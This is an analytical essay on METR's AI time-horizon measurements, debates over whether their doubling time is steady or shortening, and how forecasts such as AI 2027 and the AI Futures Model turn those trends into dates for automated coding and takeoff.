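Task horizons for computer use are much shorter than for some other kinds of work, but they have grown at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling. Part of the gap may come from clumsy tools rather than weak reasoning. The OSWorld paper, which tested desktop work using images of the screen, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where models can read a web page's code and do not need to aim a mouse.

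The growth rate also differs for driving. Tesla's software takes 20 months to double its performance. A four-month doubling time gives five doublings in that period, or 32-fold growth.

For some work, length isn't a useful measure of difficulty. GPT-4o mini's success on questions about videos hardly depended on how much of the video was relevant. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to the price of the job, although price should roughly track the hours of work involved. This result, which METR could not explain, shows that two collections of realistic programming tasks can differ in whether longer, higher-priced jobs are harder for a model.

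The assumed slope can also distort the growth rate. LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, has a much steeper success curve than METR's tasks. Applying METR's slope to LiveCodeBench's overall scores made horizons appear to grow faster than they did in the full analysis. If the true slope is twice the assumed one, a given improvement in the odds of success counts as twice as many horizon doublings as it should. The domains with only overall scores, including OSWorld, therefore have the least certain doubling times.

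The comparison also has a selection problem. METR warns that benchmarks tend to be cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that their creators may choose areas where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, are almost absent from the benchmarks. AI is further behind on physical work. METR's January note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

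### Research work inside AI companies

Data from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems, because the tasks come from people who need the work done. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that were two to four hours long. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. If the two kinds of task took people equally long, that difference would correspond to four doublings at METR's average slope, or a 16-fold difference in horizon within one company's research.

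If OpenAI's hours are human working time, its agents have a 50% horizon of somewhat less than two to four hours on this work. The best public models reached 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks the same month, roughly ten times as long. Fortune (2026) reported another OpenAI figure in September: more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those hours are the agents' running time, and agents usually work several times faster than people, so the figure should not be read as a horizon.

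Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data published by OpenAI and Google that AI performance on real work lags far behind performance on benchmarks and that the gap is growing. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. The central estimates of the 80% horizon on the companies' internal work are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the benchmark-based horizon is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

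Those ratios are probably too large, because 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. METR measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and its 80% horizons have been a tenth to a quarter as long as its 50% horizons. That would put the 80% horizon at three to seven hours, or 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's own ratio for OpenAI is 33 when the benchmark estimate and the internal data are for the same model.

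Impossible requests also shorten an 80% horizon sharply, an objection that Naam discusses. If no one can do 15% of the tasks, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's average slope, this makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter but reduces the 50% horizon by only a third. METR screens out broken tasks, but a busy researcher's requests may include many that are vague or unworkable.

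Naam's claim about growth matters more for takeoff. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. But the tasks that researchers choose to give their agents change over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If the four-hour tasks in October were harder than those in June, the success rate at a given length would understate the improvement. These four months of data are therefore only weak evidence of slower growth, though they are good evidence of a large gap in level.

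### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that are relevant to automating AI research and are not scored automatically. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

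These tasks are hard to train for as well as to grade. A program can check a proof or code within seconds, and reinforcement learning can use millions of such results. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then luck and execution obscure the answer. Skill at checkable work may carry over to these tasks to some extent, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

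Improvement of this kind doesn't yet give a doubling time. That would require testing several generations of models on tasks of different lengths, with models succeeding on some and failing on others. If no design is useful, the result shows only that the task is beyond current models, not by how much. Scores for philosophical arguments can be compared with people's, but they don't indicate how long a task a model could complete. Easier versions of the same tasks, graded by several experts and repeated with each new model, could supply the missing data, though they would cost far more than tasks scored by a program.

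A takeoff argument needs these measurements because research includes deciding what to work on and whether to trust a result. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If such decisions take up a fifth of the work and AI doesn't speed them up, research can become at most five times faster, even if agents do the other, checkable four-fifths instantly. METR's headline trend wouldn't reveal that limit, even if the trend were accelerating.

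The argument also depends on whether the time horizon for judgement tasks is shorter by a constant factor or grows more slowly. In 2025, METR named this as an open question about benchmarks and real work. Suppose the horizon for judgement tasks is a hundredth of the headline horizon. If both double every 3.6 months, judgement is two years behind, which only delays a fast takeoff. If the judgement horizon doubles only once a year, the gap widens fivefold every year, and people remain the bottleneck no matter how much headline growth accelerates.

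## Theoretical reasons for a steady or a shortening doubling time

If an agent's chance of making an error falls by the same proportion every year, its time horizon doubles at a steady pace. Four arguments suggest that the doubling time should shorten instead: a sufficiently general AI would have an infinite horizon, longer tasks may require fewer new skills, agents may learn to repair their mistakes, and AI may speed up AI research. Only the last of these makes progress itself accelerate. Even that acceleration would probably settle into a faster but steady pace, and limits on computing power could slow growth before then.

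### Steady growth from falling error rates

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent has a probability ε of failing each step independently, and one failure ruins the task. The agent completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Its 50% horizon, counted in steps, is the n that makes this one half:

n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln 2 / ε

The approximation works because −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small. An error rate of 1% gives a horizon of about 69 steps. If each step takes a person two minutes, that is 2.3 hours, about what METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises the horizon to about 138 steps.

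The horizon is therefore inversely proportional to the error rate. As long as ε halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months. Raising reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains why ε might fall by a constant proportion. A model's error rate typically follows a power law in compute, the computing power used to train it, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by the same proportion. AI companies have increased compute exponentially, so error rates fall exponentially and horizons grow exponentially.

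The general form of this argument is more convincing than its numbers. At the rate that Fogelson and colleagues take from language-model training, halving the error requires about 90 times as much compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms make compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. They also find that OpenAI's compute has grown about as fast as time horizons, or roughly 3.3-fold a year at the original seven-month doubling time. At those rates, effective compute takes 22 months to grow 90-fold, but horizons doubled in about a third of that time. Errors on agent tasks must have fallen much faster with compute than the language-model rate implies, or something else reduced them, such as reinforcement learning on similar tasks.

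### How well a constant failure rate fits

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human work instead of steps. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, so its success rate decays like a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task, so it can't reach a two-day horizon by working twice as long.

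The model also predicts how far horizons at higher success rates trail the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Horizon relative to the 50% horizon | Delay at a 7-month doubling time | Delay at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 66 months | 34 months |

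Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable number per AI model instead of two, fits METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own curve, though he did not run a formal statistical test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, not far from the predicted third. Under this curve, halving the failure rate per minute doubles every horizon, which also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same rate in METR's original study.

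The model fits people less well. METR's participants succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The group may also have mixed stronger and weaker participants, with the stronger ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

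### Whether the horizon must become infinite

An AI that could do anything a person can, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the doubling time must shorten first. METR called this a good argument in a January 2026 note, but added that there is little data on how sharply the trend will bend.

The argument doesn't establish when the doubling time will start to shorten. The horizon could grow exponentially for a decade and then much faster in the final year. The LessWrong post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that the reasoning "somewhat begs the question", because it assumes that such an AI will arrive. If steady growth can't produce superintelligence, the current path may simply not lead to it.

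The post also argues that superintelligence probably doesn't require an infinite horizon, since thousands or millions of years might be enough. Steady growth would reach such horizons fairly soon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 27 hours to a thousand working years would take about 16 doublings, or a little under five years.

Another post, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, argues that the horizon stays finite as long as the agent has any chance of making an error it can't recover from. Even an error rate of one in a million per step gives a horizon of about 693,000 steps. The shape of the horizon's growth therefore depends on how the error rate approaches zero. In the table, the error rate starts at 1% and reaches 0.5% after four months, falling either by the same proportion or by the same amount in each period.

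| Month | Error rate, constant proportion | Horizon in steps | Error rate, equal amounts | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 | 1% | 69 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 138 | 0.5% | 138 |
| 6 | 0.35% | 196 | 0.25% | 277 |
| 7 | 0.30% | 233 | 0.125% | 554 |
| 8 | 0.25% | 277 | 0% | infinite |

If the error rate falls by an equal amount in each period, the task horizon grows hyperbolically. Power laws in compute make it more likely that the error rate falls by a constant proportion, because under a power law errors keep shrinking but never reach zero.

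Agents can also fail because a step is too hard for them, not only because of random slips. The same post points out that METR's longer tasks have more steps and harder ones. Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes one easy decision, while making a trading tool run 30 times faster takes many difficult ones. If agents fail mainly because some steps are too hard, an AI able to do the hardest step in any human task would suddenly succeed at tasks of every length. Its horizon would grow superexponentially until random slips became the main obstacle.

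Repeated attempts at the same task suggest that difficulty matters a good deal. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which a model either passed every run of a task or failed every run in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the expected share would be about 60%. Agents therefore tend to fail particular tasks consistently, which allows for a superexponential phase. This doesn't show that one is near, because the obstacles could be many separate gaps in ability that developers close one at a time.

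Very long horizons are also hard to define, because people usually do months-long work with others. In its note, METR says its tasks don't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. Timing only successful human attempts also causes problems. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians given seven years would have failed. An AI that solved half of all such problems would be far better than people at this kind of work, yet its measured horizon would still be finite.

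### Whether longer tasks need fewer new skills

Going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks may be harder than going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks. Someone who can manage a project for a year already knows how to plan, check results and change course, and needs few new skills to manage one for two years. If models acquire skills at a constant rate and each doubling of the horizon requires fewer new skills than the last, the doubling time shortens.

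The argument leads to an infinite horizon only if the list of skills is finite. Suppose one doubling requires 100 new skills, the next 90, the next 81 and so on. The total never exceeds 1,000, so an AI that learns them all can do tasks of any length. If the total has no limit, the horizon stays finite, even if the doubling time keeps shortening.

The intuition is based on how people perform, and *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* questions whether it applies to AI. Employers use week-long trials to choose people for jobs that last years, because those who do well over a week tend to do well over longer periods. AI agents can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. Short tasks may hardly test some of the abilities that long jobs need, such as learning from months of experience or noticing that the goal has changed. If those abilities start to matter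 in tasks about a month long, doubling the time horizon around that length requires more new skills, and growth slows.

Skills for long tasks may also take longer to learn, since there are fewer examples and the results arrive later. If each doubling requires 10% fewer new skills than the last, but each skill takes about 11% longer to learn, the doubling time stays constant.

The post still describes superexponential growth as plausible within five years, mainly because an AI that can do weeks of real work might need only slight changes to do years of it. It describes this as most likely for AI research itself, based on a guess that few projects at AI companies last more than a year and that the work divides easily into short tasks. Acceleration in that work alone would still matter greatly for takeoff.

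However, METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length. The author expects that by the time agents can do a real week's work, their measured horizon will be well over a week, perhaps several months. A bend caused by this effect would therefore appear later on METR's plot than the argument seems to imply.

Being able to do week-long tasks isn't enough to complete a year-long project by stringing them together. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a one-week horizon has a 50% chance of getting through each week, and its chance of succeeding 52 weeks in a row is about one in 4.5 quadrillion. To complete a year's work half the time, it would have to succeed in 98.7% of weeks. Chaining works only if the agent, or someone else, catches the failed weeks and redoes them.

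### Agents that repair their own errors

The simple model assumes that any error ruins the task. If an agent instead catches and repairs a fraction c of its errors, the horizon becomes

n ≈ ln 2 / (ε(1 − c))

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent that repairs none of its errors has a horizon of 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of them, the horizon is about 690 steps, and at 99% it is about 6,900. Better checking can therefore lengthen the horizon a hundredfold even if the error rate per step stays the same.

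Better repair does not necessarily keep shortening the doubling time, though. Suppose the error rate and the share of errors left unrepaired both halve every eight months. The horizon then quadruples every eight months, so its doubling time stays at four months. If only the error rate had been falling before, the doubling time would have been eight months. Learning to repair errors would then shorten the doubling time once, which would appear as a break in the trend rather than a gradual curve.

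Repeated checks could produce real superexponential growth in the horizon. If each of r independent checks misses a share m of the errors, the share left unrepaired is m^r, and the checks add r × log(1/m) to the logarithm of the horizon. If agents make more checks every year and each check also gets more accurate, the logarithm of the horizon curves upward. But checks by the same model tend to miss the same errors. If 5% of errors come from misunderstandings that every check would repeat, repair can lengthen the horizon at most 20-fold.

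If agents often recovered from their mistakes, their failure rate might fall as a task went on. The researcher Gus Hamilton looked for such a decline by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the overall time scale. The failure rate is constant when k equals 1, falls during a task when k is smaller, and rises when k is larger. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because of these results.

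The explanation for exponential growth still holds after this change. Ord notes that k stayed near 0.6 as models improved and that progress came from a lower failure rate throughout the task. If k doesn't change, the 50% horizon is a fixed multiple of s, so if s grows exponentially, the horizon does too. The data show no steady fall in k towards the human value. Such a fall would have suggested that agents were learning to handle long tasks as people do.

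Zhao also shows that these curves can't establish whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but the half-life is one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. The agent's average success rate is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 73% at one hour would give 28% at four hours and under 1% at 16. The agent appears to become more reliable as a task goes on only because its successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier half.

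Running the same task twice helps distinguish the two explanations. With a constant failure rate, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the failure rate falls during a task, the second hour carries less risk than the first, so two one-hour runs are as risky as one run of more than two hours. If the rate rises, two one-hour runs are as risky as one run of less than two hours. In Zhao's model, the single run with the same risk is 2^(1/k) times as long as each of the two runs, which is four hours for a k of 0.5 and about 1.4 hours for a k of 2.

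Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no reliable evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models on TH1, the results suggested a rising one. The evidence for a rise was weaker on TH1.1, and it disappeared there when Zhao used only tasks with human baselines. The test assumes that separate runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. A real rise could mean either that errors compound or that tasks get harder for AI faster than human time suggests. Testing the same task at several lengths could distinguish these explanations. For now, METR's data give little support to the idea that agents' ability to recover is shortening the doubling time.

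### Feedback from automated research

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August, models the feedback from AI research automation, starting from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In applications to AI, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because new ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

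That changes if AI does the research. The amount of labour is then the available compute C times the efficiency A, and replacing L with C × A gives

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A, and the doubling time keeps shortening. If compute is fixed and λ exceeds β by 0.15, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before, and efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date. If β exceeds λ by 0.15, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before. Whether growth runs away or gradually slows therefore depends on a small difference between two numbers that are hard to measure.

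Ord's main objection is that the equation treats every improvement as immediately available for making the next one. But an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each generation adds. Capability can become infinite in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that period.

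Ord considers that very unlikely. In seconds, an AI can rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but better training methods take months and new chip-making machines can take decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so on their own they would soon run out of improvements.

Ord therefore finds the following sequence plausible. Capability first grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes superexponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster. Capability finally levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

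The table illustrates the middle of this sequence. Each generation doubles capability, and the first takes 3.6 months.

| Month | Doublings completed, constant generation time | Each generation 10% shorter, minimum one month | Each generation 10% shorter, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| 36 | 10 | 22 | infinitely many |
| 48 | 13 | 34 | – |

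The last two columns are identical for the first two years. A hyperbola would fit those years well, but its prediction of infinite capability in the third year would be wrong if there was a minimum. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out runaway growth. For example, growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months are superexponential, but capability would never become infinite if that pattern continued. Generation times would be more informative, and Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report them.

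The return to exponential growth wouldn't make takeoff gradual, because the speed of takeoff depends as much on how long the doubling time is as on whether it is still shortening. If capability doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord also points out that research running ten times faster would produce a decade of progress each year even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

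Ord considers time horizons a poor measure of this feedback. A horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite if the machine never fails. An AI with an infinite METR horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's suite perfectly, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A longer horizon also doesn't by itself shorten the generation time. Horizons could grow very quickly without a fast takeoff, and generation times could fall sharply while horizons grew at an ordinary pace.

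### Limits on compute and on training for long tasks

Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption about research, that progress depends on compute for experiments and not on the supply of researchers. In their model the growth rate of the horizon is

g_H = γ · (g_C + (λ/β) · g_E)

where g_C and g_E are the growth rates of compute for training and for experiments, and γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective training compute. The exponents λ and β again stand for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to it. Halving the growth of compute would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 7.2.

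Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same training methods. Within each family, the horizon followed a power law in compute. A single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation, after allowing for each family's starting level on each benchmark. But growth levelled off slightly for the largest models, and most of the horizons came from benchmark scores instead of METR's tests. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

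AI companies can't increase their spending at the recent pace indefinitely. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI projections in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. This slowdown would delay month-long horizons by several years. Rein made a similar point to AXRP, comparing METR's trend to an economic trend that depends on whether companies can keep paying for ever larger data centres.

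The speed-up in 2024 is a problem for strict proportionality. In the series that Whitfill and colleagues compiled, OpenAI's compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025, but horizons started to double much faster partway through that period. Something other than total compute must have changed, and the shift towards reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. Horizons may now respond more strongly to compute than they used to. If so, slower growth in compute would still lengthen the doubling time, but from a shorter starting value.

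Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model also rules out runaway feedback by assumption. If AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, adding more researchers changes little and compute sets the pace. If they can get the same knowledge from fewer or smaller experiments, research can speed up even when compute growth does not. The disagreement between the feedback argument and the compute argument is largely about how far researchers' work can substitute for experiments.

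Reinforcement learning on longer tasks also takes more compute per attempt. If compute use rises in proportion to task length, the compute for a million attempts at one-hour tasks is enough for only 25,000 attempts at 40-hour tasks. If a model also needs as many attempts at long tasks as at short ones, each doubling of the horizon doubles the training compute required. Training compute that grows 3.3-fold a year would then support a doubling time of about seven months, roughly twice as long as the one METR measured in November 2026. Skills that carry over from shorter tasks would loosen this limit.

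Running the agents may also become expensive. Rein said in 2025 that METR allowed agents about 8 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task, and that this still cost at most a tenth as much as a skilled person on the longer tasks. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to use more computing time.

More compute can't remove every delay, because a year-long project may involve waiting for customers to react or for a laboratory experiment to finish. If an AI can learn to run such projects only by seeing how they turn out, the generation time for that skill can't fall much below a year. An AI could avoid the wait if it learned enough from week-long projects, as the argument about fewer new skills implies it would.

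## How forecasting models turn each shape into dates and scenarios

Forecasters turn a growth curve into a date by choosing the time horizon at which AI could take over some kind of work and calculating when the curve reaches that threshold. The shape of the curve hardly affects the date if the threshold is two or three doublings away, but it can move the date of a distant threshold by years. Many models also account for AI speeding up AI research by automating it, which can make the time horizon grow faster than exponentially even when the forecaster has assumed an exponential trend.

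### Near and distant thresholds

The table starts from METR's November 2026 figures, a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. From there, n doublings take 3.6 × n months if the doubling time stays constant, 36 × (1 − 0.9^n) months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 36 × (1.1^n − 1) months if each takes 10% more.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months, each doubling 10% longer | Months, constant | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
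|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 29 | 22 | 17 |
| Ten working years | 9.5 | 53 | 34 | 23 |
| 125 working years | 13.2 | 90 | 47 | 27 |

The best horizon would reach a working month in early September 2027 if the doubling time stays constant and in mid-August if it shortens. If the 27-hour estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the date would move by about three and a half months, so measurement error affects the one-month date more than the shape of the curve does. The horizon would reach 125 working years, the distant threshold in the Bayesian comparison of curves, in October 2030 with a constant doubling time and in February 2029 with a shortening one.

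The threshold also matters less if growth is superexponential. Raising it from ten working years to 125 adds 13 months with the constant doubling time but only four months with the shortening one, because the later doublings are so short.

Nobody knows which threshold is right. Cotra suspects that very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones. An hour-long job like debugging a failing test is almost impossible to divide, but a team can split a month-long project into parts. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some acting as managers who assign the work. Eighty hours is 1.6 doublings away, or less than six months.

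Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But even a two-month threshold is 3.6 doublings away, which would take 13 months at a constant doubling time and 11 if the doublings shorten. On this view, the shape of the growth curve has little effect on when AI could take over large software projects. The shape affects the date much more for forecasters who think the threshold is measured in years.

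### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the modelling behind the scenario's dates. It estimates when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, and do it 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

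Their simpler model extends METR's trend from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland set that threshold at ten working years and Jurkovic at a month and a half. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects that take the best engineers about six months. He converted this to ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work and its participants slower than the best engineers.

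Lifland and Jurkovic both used an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about seven months and its figure of 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and in the slowing case, 10% more.

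With these central values, the curves reach the two thresholds on the following dates, counting from March 2025 and leaving out every later adjustment.

| Growth | 1.5 working months (10 doublings) | 10 working years (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Constant doubling time | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | February 2031 | March 2039 |

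The model then added about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. The model also included a speed-up in research from AI. In Lifland's central case, AI made software progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrived. This speed-up applied to all three shapes, so even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially.

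A simulation repeated the calculation many times, drawing most inputs from ranges, such as 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time. Lifland's median date was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. The median is earlier than any date in the table's right-hand column, and much of the difference comes from the assumed research speed-up.

Lifland placed more weight on another model, which relies less on the shape of the horizon curve. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, and adds time for each ability that the benchmark doesn't test. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's central estimates included 18 months for longer tasks, seven for speed and cost, and six for working without automatic feedback. The model's median was December 2028. After allowing for factors outside both models, Lifland's overall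 median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. The scenario's date fell in one of the most likely single years in the models, but was earlier than either forecaster's overall median.

### The criticism of the curve

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of these models. AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario, replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

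One of titotal's objections was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, that date is 45 months after the start, in December 2028, whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because in their theory the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. One minute is 3.9 doublings below 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time at one minute would have been about 6.8 months, and the horizon would reach infinity after 68 months instead of 45.

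This answers the objection but also shows how much of the result is assumed. The end date depends only on the current doubling time, which METR measures, and the rate at which it shortens, which nobody has measured. The original model fixed that rate at 10% in every superexponential run.

Titotal also found that the model gave implausible results when run backward from 2025, both for past horizons and for how much AI had already sped up research. The forecasters traced this largely to a programming error. The research speed-up was supposed to grow slowly at first, reaching a factor of 1.87 halfway through the simulation, but the program had it reach 3.06. Software accounted for half of AI progress in the model, so at that point AI was advancing at about twice its 2024 pace instead of the intended 1.4 times. Correcting the error moved the median date by about nine months.

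This and other corrections, several prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The biggest change in a May 2025 revision was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which added 13 months. Replacing the fixed chance of superexponential growth with one that rises as horizons get longer added only five months. In this model, assumptions about how AI speeds up research mattered at least as much as the assumed shape of the horizon curve.

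The forecasters agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the past data, and that the recent speed-up in METR's measurements was not strong evidence of superexponential growth. They admitted that their reasoning was underdeveloped when they published, but concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%, based on the theoretical arguments about infinite horizons and general skills for long tasks.

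Lifland also tried to estimate the rate of shortening by intuition, comparing the difficulty of different jumps in task length before working out what the answers implied. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years implied about 30%. If that is right, horizons would grow almost exponentially until they reached weeks or months and then accelerate sharply, and the measurements made so far would show little sign of the acceleration. The authors call this weak evidence, which is fair because it rests on one engineer's judgement about tasks of a kind that no AI had attempted.

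### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced both models in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", which is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old ones did, largely because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before that point.

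It also measures progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, multiplied by the gains from better software. If the first doubling of the horizon needs τ tenfold increases in effective compute, and each later doubling needs d times as much as the one before, then n doublings need

C(n) = τ(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

tenfold increases. When d equals 1, the formula becomes τ × n, so the horizon grows exponentially with each tenfold increase. The central setting is 0.92, which makes each doubling 8% easier than the last. Twelve doublings would lengthen an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes, METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6, to about 2.4 working years. They need 12τ when d is 1 and 7.9τ when d is 0.92.

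The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows. If its growth rate halves, each doubling of the task horizon takes twice as long. If automating AI research speeds that growth up, doublings get shorter even when d is 1. The same value of d can therefore produce a curve that bends upward or downward.

The model's dates are very sensitive to d. When the model came out, Lifland's median date for the automated coder was early 2032, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median of late 2029. A reader who set d to 1 in that version got 2042. The long delay makes sense because the model's developers expect growth in compute and research staff to slow. The more effective compute a forecast requires, the more of it has to accumulate during the slow years.

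Later changes to the inputs also moved the dates, though by much less. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because METR's revised suite showed a faster trend and new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one after seeing how capable Opus 4.6 was. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

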